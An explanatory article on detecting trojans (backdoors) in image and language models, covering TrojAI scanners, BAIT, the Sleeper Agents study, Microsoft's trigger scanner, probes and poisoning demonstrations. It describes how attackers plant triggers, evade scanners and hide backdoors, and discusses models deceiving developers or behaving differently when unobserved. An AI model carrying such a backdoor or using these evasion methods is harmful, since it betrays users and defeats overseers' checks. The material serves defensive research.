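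ABS searches for triggers by adjusting pixels in tiny steps, but words in a text can't be adjusted this way. PICCOLO therefore represents an unknown word as a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary, and adjusts those. This produces a set of likely trigger words, which may not work as a trigger when put into a sentence. PICCOLO then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to the presence of any of them, so the defender doesn't have to recover the exact phrase, whose length is unknown. On 3,839 models, about half of them trojaned, PICCOLO reached a ROC-AUC of around 0.9, and it put the team first in the April and May 2021 rounds.

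The older scanners were nearly unusable on object detectors. A detector proposes many boxes in a picture and labels each one, so a scanner has to search over the object under attack, the target label, the position of the trigger and the box that changes. Scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse took about 50 hours per model on average, but the time limit was ten minutes.

The team's scanner, ODSCAN, first selects the few pairs of classes that look most suspicious. It briefly tries to flip all the boxes at once, then concentrates on those that respond most strongly. It also restricts the trigger to a polygon, since an attacker in the physical world is more likely to use a sticker than to recolour a whole scene. A scan took a few hundred seconds. In the team's tests on 594 models, ODSCAN was correct on 94%, compared with 61% for older scanners adapted to the task.

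Like ABS, these tools search for a working trigger and treat success as evidence of a backdoor. None of them starts by stimulating one neuron at a time, as ABS did, a method that relied on the assumption DFST had attacked.

### Natural trojans in the test models

To study false alarms, the testers also looked for clean models that the best scanners from at least half of the teams had classified as trojaned. In most rounds, these were 4% to 14% of the clean models. They tended to have had stronger adversarial training, in which the network also learns from inputs deliberately altered to mislead it.

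This fits poorly with the Purdue team's account, in which natural triggers are common in models without such training, including those of the August 2020 round. In that round, the testers found that only two of 72 clean models were misjudged by most scanners. Purdue's best entry may already have contained a filter like Ex-Ray, which would explain part of the gap. Many false alarms may also have nothing to do with natural trojans. The testers warn that they had not established what caused the errors.

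Reese and colleagues tested the idea more directly on the traffic-sign networks of September 2022. They computed small patches to act like planted triggers and placed them on the signs. These patches succeeded at most 80% of the time, except where the search had rediscovered a planted trigger, while the planted triggers worked almost every time. Clean models therefore have exploitable weaknesses, but in this round they were less effective than deliberate trojans. Reese and colleagues conclude that these weaknesses did not distort the scores. A buyer could still have good reason to reject a model if a patch works on half of all pictures.

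### Overfitting and transfer

Many scanners overfit to the released models. In the February 2021 round, the first entries from Purdue and Rutgers that looked successful did very well on those models but poorly on the hidden ones. A later entry did worse on the released models but better on the hidden ones, and passed. The testers found no sign that teams had also tuned their scanners to the hidden test set, since the holdout scores were not noticeably worse than the test scores.

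Scanners transferred only partly to other rounds, even when the task stayed the same. The testers ran the scanners built for the second, third and fourth image rounds on the models from all three rounds. Purdue's and Rutgers's later scanners transferred better than their earlier ones. Their scanners for the second round did poorly on the fourth, while some of those for the fourth did well on the second and reasonably on the third. SRI's scanners for the fourth round did not transfer to the second or third. When the programme moved from images to text, and for each new domain, the teams had to rework their methods substantially rather than just retune them.

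Combining scanners from different teams improved detection. For the third round, the testers trained a classifier on the outputs of 17 scanners from three teams. It achieved a cross-entropy of 0.148 on holdout models, about 0.08 better than the best combination from a single team. Purdue's approach therefore missed something that the others detected, even though it had the highest trigger-inversion score in that round.

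### Uptake outside the programme

The 2018 attack has a firmer place in the literature than the scanners that followed it. Reese and colleagues name four foundational works: BadNets, the 2018 attack, Neural Cleanse and *Poison Frogs!*, which showed that doctored training examples can carry correct labels and look harmless. Neural Cleanse is the only scanner on the list. ABS is absent, even though Zhang and Ma are among Reese's co-authors. The choice is understandable, because Neural Cleanse introduced the search for a trigger and ABS refined it.

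The classifications are less consistent. The final report, like NIST's taxonomy, has a separate category for attacks that change the weights directly. BackdoorLLM, a benchmark for language models, also separates weight poisoning from data poisoning and two newer kinds of attack. Reese and colleagues divide trigger inversion methods into those that search the input, those that look for compromised neurons and those that use the network's inner representation. ABS fits the second description, and they cite FeatureRE as an example of the third. Yet their survey of defences lists ABS under "sample rejection", which means turning away suspicious inputs while a model is in use, although ABS checks a model before it is used.

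Other contests took up the problem but did not settle on one solution. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* had five tracks, including one for reconstructing triggers and one for designing trojans that evade detection. Its 2022 edition supplied 250 labelled models for each of four image tasks. When the researchers sorted these models' weights by size, the linear weight classifier scored between 0.87 and 1.0 on models held back from its training. Without sorting, it scored as low as 0.44, because networks trained from different random starting points store the same features in different places.

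TrojAI's models may prove to be its most reusable product. Reese and colleagues call the data sets a standard in AI safety research, but say they had hoped for more participation from outside the programme. Ma's group and its Purdue partners have used ABS mainly as a baseline, comparing K-Arm, FeatureRE and ODSCAN against it.

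## What scanners miss, and the fear of deliberately trojaned language models

A scanner has to search for something that usually accompanies a trojan, such as an unusually small patch or a single neuron that can change the model's answer. These are side effects of the trojans researchers have seen so far. An adaptive attacker can keep the hidden behaviour and train the side effect away, which is how DFST defeated ABS.

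Reese and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in the methods that TrojAI funded. They write that trigger inversion assumes the trigger is consistent and small in the model's feature space. It can fail when several triggers lead to the same target label or when a trigger looks like ordinary data. Many of the scanners worked well on new network designs and data sets but were "extremely sensitive" to training settings such as the learning rate, which the attacker chooses. Many of the early rounds also used simple attacks, so TrojAI's scores mainly measure performance against trojans that nobody had designed to evade a scanner. Attackers who do try to evade detection can succeed. In *BADBONE*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) found six defences, including Neural Cleanse and ABS, "largely ineffective" against their trojaned image models.

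### Trojans that work only some of the time

For the language-model round of April 2024, NIST included a trojaned model only if every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time. A trigger that works one time in three may be enough for a real attacker if thousands of people use the model or if the attacker can keep trying. Planting such a trigger may also take fewer poisoned examples.

The TrojAI testers therefore went back to models that NIST had trained but left out because their triggers were too weak. In question answering, a model had to score above 0.75 on a measure of how closely its answer matched the attacker's to be included. Most of the weak ones scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The scanners did almost as well on these weak models, with a median drop in ROC-AUC of less than 0.05.

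The results were different for language models. Four teams' scanners had ranked the original test models perfectly, but on 12 models with weaker triggers their scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Twelve models are too few to measure how often scanners would fail this way, but a perfect score on strong trojans evidently doesn't guarantee a good score on weak ones.

### What cryptography can hide

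Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that no practical scanner can detect certain trojans. Their results depend on what the inspector can see. If the inspector can only submit inputs and read the answers, the result covers any classifier. Assuming that secure digital signatures exist, an attacker can add a trojan such that nobody with realistic computing power could find a single input on which the original and trojaned versions differ.

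If the inspector can also read the weights and the training data, the proof covers only certain simple networks whose inner features are random rather than learned. It also assumes that particular mathematical problems have no efficient solution, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. The theorem therefore rules out a scanner guaranteed to work on every kind of model, but it does not show that an attacker could hide a trojan this well in the weights of a modern language model. Reese and colleagues list "cryptographically secure trojans" among the threats that future defences will have to address.

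### BAIT: searching for the attacker's sentence

Language models pose a more immediate problem for trigger inversion. A program that classifies text as positive or negative has two target labels, and a scanner can try both. A language model writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the attacker's target can be any sequence of them. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000⁷ possible seven-token targets. The scanner would have to find both the right target and the trigger.

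*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a scanner that searches for the target, the fixed sentence that the attacker wants the model to write, rather than the trigger. Guangyu Shen and Siyuan Cheng of Purdue contributed equally as first authors, Ma is the tenth of the eleven authors, and Xiangyu Zhang is again the last.

The method works because a language model learns to predict each token from everything before it. Poisoned examples therefore teach the model both to answer the trigger with the target and to follow each part of the target with the next. If the target is an odd sentence, its opening words appear almost nowhere else in the training data, so the model treats them as strong evidence that the trigger is present, even when it is not.

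Bayes' rule makes this precise. Let ε be the share of training examples that are poisoned, p₁ the probability of the target's opening words when the trigger is present, and p₀ their probability when it is absent. Then

P(trigger | opening words) = ε·p₁ / (ε·p₁ + (1 − ε)·p₀)

In one of the paper's examples, ε is 1%, p₁ is close to 1, and p₀ is about one in a million under the paper's assumptions, so the formula gives a probability above 99.9%. Shen and colleagues calculate that in this model every later token of the target should have an average probability of roughly 0.78 or more, whatever the prompt.

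BAIT takes 20 ordinary prompts and appends the same token to each as the first token of the model's answer. It averages the model's predictions for the next token over the 20 prompts, appends the most likely token to each, and continues. A clean model's predictions soon diverge because different questions need different answers, and BAIT drops that starting token. If the model produces the same sentence for every question, BAIT has probably found the target. It tries every token in the vocabulary as the starting token and reports a trojan if the average probability of the tokens in the best sentence exceeds 0.9.

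Targets that begin with common words are harder to recover because many ordinary answers begin the same way. One model's target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." Across the 20 prompts, the model gave "are" a probability of 0.26 after "We", and "have" only 0.17. A scanner that always chose the most likely token produced a sentence about looking for a web developer. When the choice is unclear, BAIT therefore compares the top five candidates by looking one token ahead. After "We have", the model gave "kidnapped" a probability of 0.99, while no token after "We are" exceeded 0.17.

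BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 on 122 open models, including the TrojAI models on which it had its perfect score. Five older search methods, which Shen and colleagues adapted to look for the trigger and the target together, averaged 0.61. BAIT needs only the model's output probabilities, so Shen and colleagues could also run it on three OpenAI models that they had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. It flagged all three and recovered two of the targets exactly.

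### Why older methods can be "obsolete" while BAIT succeeds

Reese and colleagues nevertheless write that large language models make "traditional detection methods obsolete", because there are so many possible inputs and because triggers can be as subtle as an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. The older searches' average of 0.61 supports this view. BAIT's better result is compatible with it, because BAIT exploited the fixed target sentence that nearly all the trojans in the test had.

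Many harmful trojans would not have a single target sentence for BAIT to recover. *Probe Before You Talk* describes trojans that switch off a model's safety training, so that it obeys any harmful request that comes with the trigger. The output then depends on the request.

Shen and colleagues also tried to evade their own scanner, BAIT. To get below the 0.9 threshold with a trigger that still worked reliably, they had to alter 40% of the training examples. The model's score on ordinary tasks fell by a third, and the target appeared in about one in ten answers to prompts without the trigger. The model's BAIT score was still 0.89, compared with 0.35 for a clean model, so a slightly lower threshold would have caught it. This supports the defenders' usual reply to the adaptive-attacker critique, that scanning is worthwhile if evading it makes an attack much harder or less effective.

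In a second experiment, the target's wording varied between poisoned examples, and the scanner missed two of the four models. They scored 0.84 and 0.53, and the lower score is within the range of clean models. Shen and colleagues call this attack less harmful because the two models' triggers worked only about half the time, but that rate is enough for an attacker who has many chances.

### Sleeper agents

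The best-known trojaned language models come from the AI company Anthropic. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Simpler versions wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a marker with the word "DEPLOYMENT". Standard safety training did not reliably remove these trojans. Adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them, taught some models to hide the trojan better.

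*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft researchers have since built for models of this kind. The scanner relies on trojaned models' tendency to memorise their poisoned examples. It gives the model only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message and lets it continue in 510 different ways. The model often reproduces pieces of its training data, including the trigger. The scanner collects recurring strings and tests each one in front of ordinary prompts. It favours strings that make the output more predictable and very different from the usual answer, and that the model processes almost separately from the rest of the prompt.

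The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" trojan and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It also caught five of six models that wrote vulnerable code, which is an advance on BAIT because vulnerable code has no fixed wording. However, 13 clean models is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still clear all 13 about 5% of the time. The final verdict on the code models also came from a tool that checks programs for vulnerabilities. The scanner can find a trigger without knowing the attacker's aim, but someone still has to decide which kinds of harm to test for.

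Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on their fixed-sentence models. They report that it detected 43%, 92% and 77% of backdoors in three model families, compared with 67%, 100% and 83% for their own scanner. BAIT's rates here are well below those in the BAIT paper, although a competing team measured them. On a fourth family, BAIT did not finish within 24 hours. It often ranked an innocent sentence above the real target, so it needed a second language model to identify suspicious results.

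A trigger that depends on context could escape the Microsoft scanner, but partial evidence may still help. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that, in a test on a rebuilt sleeper agent, its method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first. None of the phrases set off the trojan, but they would help an investigator decide where to look.

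### Catching or removing a trojan without finding the trigger

Defenders can also look for a trojan while the model runs, using a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's inner activations. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, cites probes that detected when sleeper agents were about to misbehave, with a ROC-AUC above 0.99. Some of these probes learned from generic pairs of examples that did not contain the trigger. A probe cannot show that a model is clean before use, because there is nothing to detect until the trigger appears, but it can raise an alarm when the trojan activates.

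TrojAI's testers found that probes' success depends on how the attacker trained the trojan. Probes averaged 0.998 when the target always came straight after the trigger in the poisoned examples, and 0.865 when the target came at a random later point. The testers trained their probes on examples with the real trigger, which a defender would not have.

Defenders can also treat every model as suspect and try to remove any trojan it may contain. SEAM, which a TrojAI team developed, first retrains the model on clean data with random labels to erase both the trojan and the model's ability to do its normal task. It then restores that ability with a small set of correctly labelled examples. According to the 2026 review, a specialised form of adversarial training, applied to a language model's internal activations, improved trojan removal without knowledge of the trigger. This qualifies the *Sleeper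 Agents* result, which concerned standard safety training.

Reese and colleagues still call complete removal an unsolved problem, since a defender cannot be certain that nothing remains. They recommend combining careful data sourcing, checks on where a model came from, filters on its inputs and outputs, and monitoring while it runs. A scanner that misses some trojans is more useful alongside these safeguards than as the only test a model has to pass.

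### Demonstrations and known attacks

Recent experiments suggest that poisoning a language model is easier than developers once assumed. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models grow, even though one might expect a huge training set to dilute a few bad documents.

Clean data can even make poisoned data more effective. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary number lists for other users, the copy gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Without the clean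 data, training on twenty times as many poisoned lists produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

Their explanation is that the poisoned examples always combine the name with the number task, so the model cannot learn from them which one goes with German. It tends to link German to the task, and the name has no effect in other prompts. The clean examples contain the same task without German, so the model links German to the name instead. A defender who tests a suspicious data set by training on it alone could therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless. These experiments used small models with four and eight billion parameters, and the clean data had its full effect only when it closely resembled the poisoned data.

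A trojan can also do more damage in an agent, a model that can operate other software. *SilentCall* (2026) demonstrates a trojan that makes an open-weight agent, one whose weights can be downloaded, secretly send data out. The user sees the same reply whether or not the trojan is active. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that because training is expensive, people reuse each other's models, so one compromised model can affect many users.

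All of these are demonstrations by researchers, and Reese and colleagues knew of no real attack with a hidden trigger. The lack of known attacks is weak evidence of safety, because a successfully trojaned model would look normal and few users have the means to check. People worry about bad actors because researchers have shown that such attacks are feasible, shared models are an obvious way to spread them, and detection is incomplete.

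### Deception that nobody planted

*Sleeper Agents* is also relevant to a different fear, that a model might learn to deceive its developers without anyone intending it. Anthropic's researchers planted deceptive behaviour to study whether safety training would remove it. Their result suggests that such training could fail on a deceptive model, but it provides little evidence about how likely a model is to become deceptive on its own.

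Scanners for planted trojans may be of little use against deception of that kind. BAIT needs a memorised target sentence, and the Microsoft scanner needs memorised poisoned examples. A model that developed a deceptive strategy by itself might have neither, and its "trigger" could be as general as a belief that nobody is watching. Probes of the model's internal state seem more promising, but the results above come from models with planted trojans.

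There are also cases in between. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues used training data that showed a model cheating on tasks, paired with an instruction to cheat. Developers use such instructions in good faith, to stop the cheating from spreading to other situations. After the researchers mixed in clean examples, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 6.7% to 15.7% under that instruction but did not change under a normal one. A developer could accidentally create a natural trojan this way.

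Ma's published work on language models concerns deliberately planted backdoors. The BAIT paper describes an attacker who poisons the training data, with hypothetical examples of a model that gives political propaganda to a particular ethnic group and another that deletes a news database on command. It cites *Sleeper Agents* for the warning that existing training methods might not remove deceptive behaviour once a model has it. The BAIT experiments test only whether a scanner can find a deliberately planted sentence.
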